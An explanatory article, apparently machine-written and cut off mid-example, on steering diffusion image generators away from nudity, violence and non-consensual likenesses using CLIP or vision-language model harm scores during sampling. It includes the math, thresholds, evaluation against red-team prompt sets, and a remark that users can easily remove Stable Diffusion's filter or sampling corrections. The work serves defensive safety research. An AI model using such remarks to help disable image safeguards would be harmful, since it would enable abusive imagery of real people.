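# Steering diffusion models away from unsafe images with an outside image-and-text model

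## How a diffusion model makes an image, and where a safety measure can act

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, the user describes the picture they want in a prompt, which influences every step. These systems can also produce pictures that their operators want to prevent, such as violent scenes and sexualised likenesses of real people.

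One way to prevent unsafe images is to intervene while the image-making model, or *generator*, is still forming the picture. At each step, a program estimates the finished picture and passes the estimate to a separate model that relates pictures to text, the *outside model*. The outside model scores the estimate for the forbidden subject, and the program uses the score to steer the remaining steps away from that subject. This process does not change either model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) describes a method of this kind for Stable Diffusion, and *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) describes one for a wider range of generators.

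Early in 2026, people used Grok, the AI tool on the social media platform X, to make fake images of real people with their clothing changed or removed (The Journal, *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

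### Adding noise and taking it away

Let $x_0$ stand for a clean image, written as a long list of pixel values. Let $\epsilon$ stand for a list of the same length that holds random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Mixing the two gives a noisy image:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the noising steps from 1 to $T$, the last step. The number $a_t$ is the cumulative signal level, which most papers write as $\bar{\alpha}_t$. It is close to 1 at the first step, where the image is almost intact, and close to 0 at the last, where almost only noise remains. For example, when $a_t$ is 0.36, the image has weight 0.6 in the mixture and the noise has weight 0.8.

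A neural network learns to undo the mixing. The training program draws a clean image, a step and a noise list at random, mixes them by the formula above, and gives the network the noisy result together with the step number. The network returns a prediction of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error, an objective that Carvajal Reyes (2024), in *Safe Sampling for Score-based Models*, writes in essence as

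$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all the random draws. In a text-to-image generator the network takes the prompt as a further input.

Given a noise prediction, one can solve the mixing formula for the clean image, with the prediction in the place of the unknown noise:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

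The *clean estimate* is the finished image as predicted from a partly denoised one. It is available at every step, and outside steering depends on it because a model trained on ordinary pictures can recognize little in an image that is mostly noise.

The clean estimate is poor at the start of denoising and improves towards the end, for two reasons. First, computing it multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $\sqrt{1-a_t}/\sqrt{a_t}$, which is about 10 when $a_t$ is 0.01 and one third when $a_t$ is 0.9. Second, a network that minimises squared error learns to return an average over all the noise lists compatible with its input, so the clean estimate is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. When the noise is heavy, there are a great many such images, and their average shows only blurred colour and a rough layout.

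### One step of the sampler

A sampler is the procedure that carries pure noise down to a finished image by repeated prediction. A common choice is DDIM, short for Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models. Its deterministic step from $t$ to $t-1$ is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The sampler predicts the noise, computes the clean estimate, and mixes the two again at a slightly lower noise level. A more general step adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and shrinks the second coefficient to $\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}-\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 0$, no randomness is added after the start, so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same image. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues explain that DDIM works with a network trained in the ordinary way because its intermediate images obey the same mixing formula, and that it reaches a meaningful image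 in far fewer steps than the original procedure.

For example, suppose a pixel has a noisy value of 1.0, the network predicts a noise of 0.8, and $a_t$ is 0.36. The clean estimate is then (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.6. If the next signal level is 0.64 (a larger jump than a real sampler makes), the next noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

If something outside the generator lowers the clean estimate from 0.6 to 0.1 before the mixing, the next noisy value becomes 0.56, and the network makes its next prediction from there. Scaling by $\sqrt{a_{t-1}}$ turns the change of 0.5 in the estimate into a change of 0.4 in the noisy value. The network itself does not change. The path from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is the *trajectory*, and a change like this, made to lower the score for a forbidden concept, is a *trajectory correction*. The safe-for-work sampler of Carvajal Reyes and colleagues makes its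 correction at this point, before the mixing.

Most current generators denoise a *latent*, a compressed representation of the image, and then use a *decoder* to turn it into pixels. All the formulas above still apply with a latent $z$ in place of $x$, and in ordinary use the decoder runs only once, after the last step. Compression saves computation, but it adds a stage to outside steering because an outside model takes pixels as input. The program has to decode the clean estimate at every step it checks, then pass the correction back through the decoder to the latent. Flow-matching models, a related family whose networks predict a velocity rather than the noise, also yield a clean estimate, but by a different formula.

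### The score, or the direction of higher probability

Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of pixel values look like photographs or drawings. A probability density $p(x)$ describes this by being high for arrangements that resemble the training images and close to zero for the rest. The *score* is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. It has one entry for each pixel value, giving how fast the log-probability rises as that value rises. Together, the entries point in the direction in which the image's probability rises fastest.

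A noise-predicting network supplies the score in disguise. For noisy images at step $t$,

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}$$

so the predicted noise, reversed and rescaled, is the direction of higher probability. This fits intuition, since an image with some of its noise removed is a more likely image.

The noise also helps the network learn the score. Fitting the score of clean images directly would require their true density, which is unknown. Carvajal Reyes explains that after adding known noise to each training image, one can compute the target exactly, and minimising the error against that target is equivalent to fitting the score of the noisy data. With little noise, the noisy density stays close to the real one. Adding more spreads it over regions that contain no training images, where sampling begins, so the network learns the score at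 all noise levels.

Multiplying a density by a constant does not change its score, because the logarithm turns the constant into a separate term whose gradient is zero. This makes outside steering much easier. A method that uses only gradients of logarithms can work with a rough positive measure of how much an image looks like $c$, without normalizing it into a probability.

### Guidance by a classifier, by the prompt and by a negative prompt

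To generate an image that fits a description $c$, a sampler needs the score of $p(x_t \mid c)$, the density of noisy images given the description. Bayes' rule connects it with two other quantities:

$$p(x_t \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid x_t)\,p(x_t)}{p(c)}$$

Take logarithms, then gradients with respect to $x_t$. The term $\log p(c)$ does not depend on the image and drops out, which leaves

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

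The first term on the right comes from a generator that does not use the description. The second is the gradient of a classifier, a model that gives the probability that an image fits $c$. Adding the two is called *classifier guidance*. The sampler replaces its noise prediction with $\epsilon_\theta - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t)$ and otherwise proceeds as before. The classifier must work on noisy images, but most classifiers are trained on clean ones. Applying the classifier to the clean estimate avoids this problem, but that estimate has the blur described earlier.

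Safety calls for the opposite sign. If $h$ is a harmful concept, subtracting $\nabla \log p(h \mid x_t)$ pushes the image away from it. Carvajal Reyes calls this negative classifier guidance and describes it as guidance towards $1 - p_h$, the probability that the image is harmless. The two are close relatives, but a line of calculus separates them. Writing $p$ for the harm probability,

$$\nabla \log (1-p) = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p$$

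Guidance towards harmlessness and the plain subtraction point in the same direction but differ in size. At a harm probability of 5%, the guidance is about one twentieth as strong as the subtraction, and at 95% it is 19 times as strong. The guidance, which is the left-hand side and follows from Bayes' rule for "not $h$", therefore fades by itself on harmless images. The plain subtraction does not, which is a good reason to switch it off when the harm score is low.

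Commercial and open generators mostly follow their prompts by another route, *classifier-free guidance*, which needs no classifier. Developers train one network both with prompts and with the prompt left blank, so that it can make a prompted and an unprompted prediction for the same noisy image. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives the missing classifier gradient as a difference of two scores, $\nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$. The sampler multiplies that difference by a strength $w$ and adds it to the unprompted prediction:

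$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the blank prompt. At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $w = 1$ the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond that prediction, which strengthens the prompt's effect. The algorithm of Tan and colleagues also uses $\hat{\epsilon}$ to compute the clean estimate, so the outside model receives a preview of the image under the strengthened prompt. When the prompt is for forbidden content, classifier-free guidance pushes the image toward that content, and a safety correction has to overcome this push.

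A *negative prompt* uses the same machinery. The user or operator writes down what should not appear, and the sampler puts the prediction for that text, $n$, in the place of the blank one:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, n) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, n)\bigr]$$

Multiplied out, this is $w$ times the prompted prediction minus $(w-1)$ times the negative one. At $w = 7$, the sampler subtracts the prediction for the unwanted text with a weight of six. The method adds almost no computation, since the sampler would have made two predictions per step anyway. But the formula doesn't measure whether the unwanted subject is in the picture, so the sampler subtracts at every step either way. The direction of the subtraction depends entirely on what the generator has learned to associate with the words.

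Carvajal Reyes and colleagues observe that most methods for making sampling safer rely on the generator's own encoding of sensitive content. They argue that an independent signal would be more flexible, because a regulator or an operator could supply the classifier and so decide what counts as harmful. They acknowledge that an outside model's scores may be unreliable in regions where it has had few or no examples. However, because the two models are independent, they need not fail on the same images.

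### What CLIP and a vision-language model take in and give out

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, consists of two encoders. One takes an image and returns a vector, that is, a fixed-length list of numbers. The other takes a piece of text, a single word or a whole sentence, and returns a vector of the same length. Training uses a large set of images with their captions and adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs do not. The usual way to compare an image vector $u$ with a text vector $v$ is the cosine similarity,

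$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which lies between −1 and 1. CLIP writes no text and answers no questions. It can still serve as a classifier for a concept that nobody trained it to detect, because anyone can write a few candidate descriptions and check which of them lies closest to the image.

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, usually a question, and produces text. A visual encoder first converts the image into tokens, the same kind of units that the language model uses for words. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. A safety check needs only the first set of probabilities. One can ask whether the image contains nudity, request a yes or no answer, and compare the probability of "Yes" with that of "No". This gives a graded score, and the question can be about anything that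 can be described in a sentence.

With either model, one can compute how the output number would change if each pixel changed slightly. Steering needs this gradient, and Carvajal Reyes and colleagues make it the only technical condition on the outside signal. This rules out any model available only through a service that returns finished text, no matter how well the model assesses images.

### Four places for a safety measure

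A safety measure can act on the prompt, on the generator's weights, on the sampling steps or on the finished image.

- A *prompt filter* has the user's words and no picture, so it can stop an open request but misses a harmful image that harmless-looking words produce.
- *Weight-level safety training*, which includes the erasure of single concepts from a generator, works from examples or descriptions that developers choose in advance, without access to the prompts and images that follow.
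- A *correction during sampling* has a preview of the particular image in the making, but only a blurred one in the early steps, when the layout is still open.
- An *output filter* has the complete image and no part in its making, so it can withhold the picture but cannot turn it into an acceptable one.

Each has known drawbacks. Tan and colleagues argue that filters block many harmless requests and that attackers can defeat them with computer-optimised prompts. They also argue that changing a model's weights requires carefully chosen training data and often lowers image quality. They propose a rival method, so they have an interest in making these criticisms, but the criticisms may still be right. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues also object to filtering in principle, because it leaves in place a model that can make the unsafe images. The same is true of correction during sampling, including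 their own method, because the generator keeps everything it has learned.

A company that offers image generation through a website controls all four places where a safety measure can act, but someone who downloads a generator can edit or delete whatever surrounds the weights. Carvajal Reyes notes that users can easily deactivate the image filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, and a correction in the sampling code is no harder to remove. Of the four measures, only the change to the weights is built into the downloaded model.

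The European Union's new Regulation depends on a similar distinction. A provider may not market a system whose purpose is to make the banned material. For other systems, the prohibition on providers applies only if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The recitals, the explanatory part of the Regulation, give several examples of safeguards: data cleaning and refusal training, which act on the weights; runtime guardrails, which act on the prompt; and content classification and filtering, which act chiefly on the output. They do not name correction during sampling, but the list is not exhaustive. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its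 likelihood, so a provider who relied on outside steering would need test results showing that it does so.

The legal category is also narrower than the subjects that steering methods usually target. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover violence or nude images of adults who are not identifiable. Because an image does not show whether the person consented, a generator steered by a nudity score can avoid violating the ban on non-consensual images only by also suppressing images that the law allows.

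## Choosing the outside model and turning its judgement into a harm score

Steering requires one number for each clean estimate, the *harm score*, which rises as the picture shows more of a forbidden concept. The sampler compares this score with a *threshold* to determine whether to correct the current step, and uses the score's gradient to determine which way to move the picture. The main weakness of the simplest construction is that its score can be a poor basis for a threshold even when its gradient is useful.

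### Similarity to a forbidden phrase

The safe-for-work sampler of Carvajal Reyes and colleagues uses the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the clean estimate and for a phrase such as "violence and nudity". An operator can change the phrase freely. We write $s_c(x)$ for this similarity between an image $x$ and a phrase $c$.

Most operators will want to exclude more than one thing. With $M$ phrases, one option is to average the similarities:

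$$s_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{c_j}(x)$$

Carvajal Reyes also defines a version that averages only the $K$ highest similarities. This is the ordinary average when $K = M$ and the single highest similarity when $K = 1$. The phrase with the highest similarity can change from one denoising step to the next. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues got better results from the highest similarity than from the average.

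Suppose a clean estimate has a similarity of 0.26 to one forbidden phrase and 0.18 to another. The average, 0.22, is below the threshold of 0.23 that Carvajal Reyes and colleagues use, but the maximum, 0.26, is above it. With a longer list, where one phrase scores 0.26 and sixteen others score 0.18, the average falls to 0.185. An operator who adds phrases to catch more unsafe images can therefore miss some that a shorter list would catch.

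The thesis version of the averaged score avoids part of this problem by starting a correction as soon as any one phrase reaches the threshold. But the gradient still comes from the average, which weights every phrase equally. In the example, the correction would steer the image away from the concept at 0.18, which the picture may not show at all, as strongly as from the one at 0.26.

### Why a cosine is not a probability

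A cosine of 0.26 does not mean a 26% chance that the picture is harmful. A cosine can even be negative, which is why Carvajal Reyes calls the score a pseudo-density. He saw no negative values in his experiments, and according to the later paper, a program could set any that occur to zero.

A more serious problem is that CLIP's training gives the absolute value no fixed meaning. As *Cross the Gap* (2025) explains, training compares cosines within a batch of $N$ images and their captions. The probability that image $n$ belongs with caption $m$ is

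$$P(m \mid n) = \frac{e^{\cos(u_n,\,v_m)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\cos(u_n,\,v_k)/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the probability reacts to a difference between cosines. Adding 0.05 to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probability does not change. Training therefore determines how far the right caption should score above the wrong ones, but not the level at which they all sit.

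The usable range of cosine scores is also narrow. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues measured how well images from unmodified Stable Diffusion matched their own prompts. The average cosine was 0.32 for captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and 0.338 for prompts designed to produce unsafe images. Images average only about a third against their full prompts, so a threshold for a phrase of one or two words has to be lower still, and differences of a few hundredths matter.

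Part of the explanation is the *modality gap*. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two completely separate narrow cones, so even a well-matched pair stays some distance apart. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Mind the Gap* attributes it to the two encoders' random starting weights and to wrongly paired captions in the training data. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed both factors in a simulated ideal case, found that the gap remained after training, and attributed it to contrastive training itself. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), earlier experiments suggest that low temperatures help maintain the gap, because at those temperatures moving the two groups of vectors together increases the training loss.

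An operator may not be able to reuse a threshold from one CLIP model with another, since 0.23 could be sensible for one version and far too high for another. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that cosines between COCO images and captions averaged around zero, which is hard to reconcile with Carvajal Reyes seeing no negative values. However, the two projects compared different texts and may have used different versions of CLIP.

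### Forbidden phrases against harmless ones

Tan and colleagues avoid the problem of the absolute level by comparing the image with two lists, one of forbidden phrases and one of harmless ones. They pool each list with a function called log-mean-exp. If $s_m^+$ are the cosines with the $M$ forbidden phrases and $s_n^-$ those with the $N$ harmless ones, then

$$L^+ = \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{s_m^+/\tau}\right), \qquad L^- = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{s_n^-/\tau}\right)$$

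The harm score is $H = L^+ - L^-$. It has the form of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something is true and the probability that it is false. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-H})$ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1.

Take the forbidden phrases at 0.26 and 0.18 again, add two harmless ones at 0.22 and 0.21, and set the temperature to 0.01, about the value in OpenAI's released CLIP models. Dividing by the temperature gives 26 and 18 on one side and 22 and 21 on the other. Then:

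- $L^+ = \log\left[(e^{26} + e^{18})/2\right] \approx 25.31$
- $L^- = \log\left[(e^{22} + e^{21})/2\right] \approx 21.62$
- $H \approx 3.69$, so $p \approx 0.976$

If the highest forbidden cosine fell from 0.26 to 0.22, $p$ would drop to about 0.43. But lowering all four cosines by 0.05 would leave $p$ at 0.976, even though the highest forbidden cosine would then be 0.21, below the threshold of 0.23.

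A $p$ of 0.976 means that the forbidden list fits the picture much better than the harmless list does, not that 97.6% of such pictures contain nudity. A different harmless list would give a different number.

The exponentials give the best match most of the weight. In the gradient of $L^+$, each phrase has a weight proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, so the phrase at 0.26 receives more than 99.9% of the weight and the phrase at 0.18 almost none. On the harmless side, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Lowering $H$ therefore moves the picture away from the forbidden phrase that fits it best and towards the harmless words that it already resembles. This should help to preserve the rest of the scene, such as the woman in a picture of a naked woman if "woman" is on the harmless list.

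Tan and colleagues say that dividing by $M$ and $N$ makes the score independent of the length of the lists. That is true if the added phrases match the image about as well as the existing ones, but not if they are irrelevant. When one phrase dominates each list, with cosines $s^+$ and $s^-$, the score is approximately

$$H \approx \frac{s^+ - s^-}{\tau} + \log\frac{N}{M}$$

For nudity, Tan and colleagues use 17 forbidden words and, as harmless words, the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, an image dataset of common objects. The extra term is then 1.77, so if the best match from each list fit the image equally well, the harm probability would be 0.85 instead of 0.5. The bias is smaller when several harmless words fit about equally well.

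Adding forbidden phrases shifts the score the other way. To stop a generator from depicting a particular person, Tan and colleagues use two phrases, the person's name and "A photo of" followed by the name. Extending the list from one person to 18 lowers the log-odds by about 2.9 when the picture resembles only one of them, equivalent to a 0.029 drop in the cosine. Suppression still worked with 18 people in their tests, but an operator who extends a list should check the scores again.

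### A yes-or-no question to a vision-language model

A word list works best for concepts that a word can name. CLIP is weak at judging subjects that depend on how the parts of a scene relate. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that CLIP compares images with text much as if the text were an unordered collection of words. CLIP would therefore give "a doctor treating a wounded soldier" and "a wounded doctor treating a soldier" similar scores for the same picture.

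With a vision-language model, Tan and colleagues ask, "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?" and take the log-odds of "Yes" over "No":

$$H(x) = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid x, q)}{p(\text{No} \mid x, q)}$$

where $q$ is the question. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, then $H$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the harm probability is two thirds. The remaining 0.1 belongs to other possible first words and has no effect. This would be a problem if the model were likely to begin with something else, since the score would then depend on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. The full instruction therefore tells the model to answer with a single word and to add no explanation.

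The main advantage of using a question is that an operator can write a definition instead of a list of words. The question could cover sexual content but exclude medical illustrations or classical sculpture, which is difficult to do with separate words. But Tan and colleagues report results for only one wording of the nudity question, so it is unclear how much such exclusions would change the score.

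Careless wording can also change a question's meaning. In their template for several people at once, the question is whether the image contains a person "and is it" the first target "and" the second, which literally describes one person who is both. Their main results for several people use CLIP, so they do not show whether this wording caused problems.

The vision-language model is also slower than CLIP. On the same graphics card, generating an image took 4.01 seconds without steering, 6.70 seconds with CLIP and 10.32 seconds with a vision-language model of 8 billion parameters.

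### A classifier trained on a few labelled images

In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, which came before either of these methods, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) trained an outside model for each task from a small number of labelled examples. A person clicks on the unwanted images from the generator, and a classifier, called a reward model, then learns the probability $r(x)$ that an image is acceptable. The harm score is $1 - r(x)$, and sampling follows the gradient of $\log r$. This is the guidance towards harmlessness from the previous section, which fades by itself on harmless images.

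With so few labels, the training has to favour catching unwanted images over sparing acceptable ones. The loss for an image with label $y$, where 1 means acceptable and 0 unwanted, is

$$-\alpha\,y\log r(x) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-r(x)\bigr)$$

Most of the tasks use $\alpha = 0.1$, so the acceptable images count a tenth as much as the unwanted ones.

For more complex pictures, Yoon and colleagues built the classifier from ResNet18, a small image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They replaced its last layer and trained the whole network on their own labels, which worked better than training only the new layer.

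#### Ensembles for rare faults

When most of the generator's images are acceptable, a person who labels a random sample will find only a few bad ones. Yoon and colleagues handled this imbalance with an *ensemble*, a group of five classifiers. Each classifier trained on all the unwanted images and on an equal number of acceptable ones, drawn at random from the larger pool. The combined score is the product of the five outputs:

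$$r(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{5} r_k(x)$$

If all five classifiers give an image 0.9, the product is 0.59. If one of them gives 0.1 instead, the product falls to 0.07, so one low score is enough to mark the image as unwanted.

The first test used a generator of handwritten sevens, of which 11.9% had a horizontal stroke through the middle. With 10 examples of these crossed sevens, a single classifier lowered the share to 1.30% and the ensemble to 0.60%. In a second test, 11.4% of generated church photographs had a stock-photo watermark. With 30 examples, a single classifier lowered the share to 3.02% and the ensemble to 1.36%. A single classifier trained on all the ensemble's data only lowered it to 3.84%, so the ensemble's advantage did not come merely from having more acceptable images.

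#### Repeated rounds for common faults

Some generators produce mostly unwanted images. When Yoon and colleagues asked a generator for pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, 68.6% of the results showed a human face, because people in the training photographs were holding up their catch. The researchers labelled 10 unwanted and 10 acceptable images, trained a classifier, generated new images with its guidance, and labelled 20 of those for the next round. The share with faces fell to 17.8% after the first round, 7.5% after the second and 2.2% after the third. Labelling the same total number of images in a single round left it at 6.8%. Later rounds help because their images include the mistakes that the current classifier still lets through.

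The lowest figures in all the tests come from adding extra steps during sampling. One technique, *recurrence*, puts noise back into the image and repeats a denoising step. Another takes several additional gradient steps on the clean estimate. The table shows results with and without these additions.

| Unwanted content | Before | Unwanted examples labelled | Labelling time | Classifier guidance alone | With extra sampling work |
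|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 11.9% | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 0.60% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on churches | 11.4% | 30 | About 3 minutes | 1.36% | 0.76% |
| Human faces with tench | 68.6% | 30, in three rounds | Up to 3 minutes | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| "Broken" bedrooms | 12.6% | 100 | About 15 minutes | 4.56% | 1.36% |
| Stray text in Stable Diffusion portraits | 23.7% | 100 | Up to 5 minutes | 3.86% | 1.24% |

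Yoon and colleagues also used the same classifiers as output filters. With the first-round tench classifier, a filter rejected any image scoring below 0.8. It discarded about three quarters of the images, yet 29.8% of those it accepted showed faces. Guidance with the same classifier reduced the share to 17.8% without discarding any images. A classifier too weak to filter finished images reliably can therefore still be useful for steering.

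These results are limited evidence about safety. None of the targets was violent or sexual, and each test concerned one narrow fault in a known kind of picture. The researchers labelled the images themselves for training and evaluation, and they judged the variety of the remaining images only by eye. The few minutes of labelling produced only the training labels. Checking the results took thousands more labels, and anyone who needs to show that such a system works would also have to collect labels for checking.

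### How early the score becomes informative

An outside model is most useful if it detects the forbidden subject while the layout can still change. Tan and colleagues tested how early detection is possible by scoring the clean estimates at successive steps for safe and unsafe prompts, averaging over 100 prompts. Early in sampling, both CLIP and the vision-language model assigned high nudity probabilities to estimates from unsafe prompts, clearly separated from those for safe prompts. In examples with famous people, a viewer could recognise the person by step 10 of 50.

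This result depends on the clean estimate. When Yoon and colleagues applied a classifier trained on ordinary images directly to the noisy image, it gave poor guidance. For the sevens and the tench, they instead trained classifiers on images with added noise.

A difference between average scores does not show how often the score is wrong for individual images. A few safe prompts with very high scores would barely change an average over many prompts, but each would trigger an unnecessary correction. An operator choosing a threshold for the early steps would need the spread of scores at each step as well as the mean.

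### Larger outside models are not always better

Tan and colleagues repeated their nudity test with CLIP models of four sizes and with InternVL2 vision-language models of 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used four *red-team prompt sets*, which are published collections of prompts selected because they defeat safety measures. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of the resulting images that a detector marks as unsafe, and averaged it over the four sets. Among the CLIP models, the average was lowest for the smallest, at about 5%, and highest for the second largest, at about 9%. For the vision-language models, from smallest to largest, it was about 5%, 6%, 16% and 7%.

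The 1-billion model did the worst of its family on harmless images, though it otherwise looks like the best. Tan and colleagues measured these images with FID, a distance between the feature statistics of two image sets, where lower means more alike. The FID was 143 with the 1-billion model and about 75 with each of the other three. It was probably higher because the 1-billion model often answered "Yes" to harmless pictures, so the sampler kept correcting images that needed no correction.

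Small differences in these rates mean little. One of the prompt sets has only 79 prompts, so a single image changes its rate by 1.3 percentage points. The CLIP comparison also can't separate the effect of size from that of origin, since the two smaller models come from OpenAI and the two larger ones from LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets and models. But the 4-billion-parameter model's result is too poor to dismiss on these grounds, and it suggests that operators should test a candidate on their own task before choosing a larger one.

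### Who writes the list, and what the outside model may not recognise

The choice of words can change the results considerably, and a narrow list can make images worse on the subjects it leaves out. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues compared three lists for their CLIP score: the single phrase "violence and nudity"; the four terms "violence", "nudity", "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "harmful"; and a set of concepts from Stable Diffusion's own image filter, which concern only sexual content. The filter's concepts reduced nudity, but the share of images marked as unsafe by Q16, a general detector of inappropriate content, rose from 30.8% to 35.9%. They suggest that steering away from sexual content alone may have produced lower-quality images that looked disturbing.

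Tan and colleagues took their 17 words from *SAFREE* (2024), a method that edits the numerical representation of the prompt. The words include "Nudity" and "Pornography", as well as "Lustful" and "Seductive", which describe a mood and could fit a picture of two clothed people embracing. The harmless list, from CIFAR-100, includes "man", "woman", "apple" and "bed", but no swimwear, statues or surgery. Operators have good reason to add these, because they are the harmless subjects most likely to resemble nudity.

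The two methods also use the forbidden words differently. *SAFREE* compares them with the prompt, and it reports failures when a harmful request is implicit. Tan and colleagues compare them with the image as it forms, which can match a forbidden word even if the prompt contains none.

The similarity between two phrases' CLIP vectors is a poor guide to whether one of them can be removed from a list as a duplicate. *Cross the Gap* points out that CLIP's training compares images with texts but never texts with one another. Two phrases for the same concept can be equally close to an image and still have quite different vectors. Comparing how the phrases score on actual images is safer.

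Labelling images requires the same kind of decision as choosing words. Yoon and colleagues had to write seven criteria for a "broken" bedroom, including a distorted bed and unrecognisable objects, and a separate list of oddities they would accept, such as garbled text. Such rules would be harder to write for violence or sexual content, where people disagree more.

Finally, a list cannot help with a concept that the outside model does not recognise. Tan and colleagues expect operators to add names as celebrities and copyright holders request it. They tested this on well-known people such as Taylor Swift and Barack Obama, chosen partly because CLIP identified them accurately, so the results apply to the people for whom the method is most likely to work. Private individuals can also be victims of fake intimate images, but CLIP has probably seen few or no captioned photographs of any one of them,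 so adding that person's name to the list would provide little or no signal. A classifier trained on labelled photographs would not depend on the name, but Yoon and colleagues tested only removing human faces in general, not one particular person's face.

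## Correcting the path at each denoising step

After the outside model produces a harm score, the sampler uses it to change the image. The safe-for-work sampler shifts its estimate of the clean image before computing the next noisy state, while Tan and colleagues' algorithm completes the ordinary step first and then shifts the new state. This difference in order greatly affects the strength of a correction early in sampling, when the layout is not yet fixed.

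### The safe-for-work step

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues apply their correction to the latents of Stable Diffusion. Let $z_t$ be the current latent, $D$ the decoder and $s$ the harm score, here CLIP's similarity between the picture and a forbidden phrase. Each denoising step then runs as follows:

1. The generator predicts the noise, and the sampler uses the prediction to compute the clean estimate $\hat z_0$.
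2. The decoder turns this estimate into pixels, $D(\hat z_0)$.
3. CLIP scores the pixels.
4. The sampler compares the score with the threshold $\eta$. If the score is lower, the clean estimate stays as it is.
5. If the score is at or above $\eta$, the sampler subtracts the step size $\gamma$ times the gradient of the log score:

$$\tilde z_0 = \hat z_0 - \gamma\,\nabla_{\hat z_0}\log s\bigl(D(\hat z_0)\bigr)$$

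6. The sampler takes the usual DDIM step, with $\tilde z_0$ in place of $\hat z_0$ and the original noise prediction.

The sampler compares the score with the threshold at every step, so it may correct an image at some steps and not at others. If the score never reaches the threshold, the sampler produces the same image that unmodified Stable Diffusion would have made from the same random numbers. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues introduced the threshold so that noise in an unreliable score would not destabilise sampling.

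The gradient of the logarithm of the score is the score's gradient divided by the score, $\nabla s / s$. With cosine scores, this division scales the gradient by a fairly similar factor throughout the relevant range above the threshold, about 4.3 at a score of 0.23 and about 3.3 at 0.30. The correction therefore works almost like a switch, zero just below the threshold and close to full strength just above it. A picture that matches the phrase more closely gets a slightly weaker push for the same score gradient.

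### One step in numbers

In this example, a single latent value is $z_t = 1$, the predicted noise is 0.5, the current signal level is $a_t = 0.25$, the next level is $a_{t-1} = 0.36$, and the step adds no fresh noise.

- The clean estimate is (1 − 0.866 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.134.
- Without a correction, the next state is 0.6 × 1.134 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.080.
- If the correction shifts the clean estimate by −0.3, to 0.834, the next state is 0.6 × 0.834 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.900.

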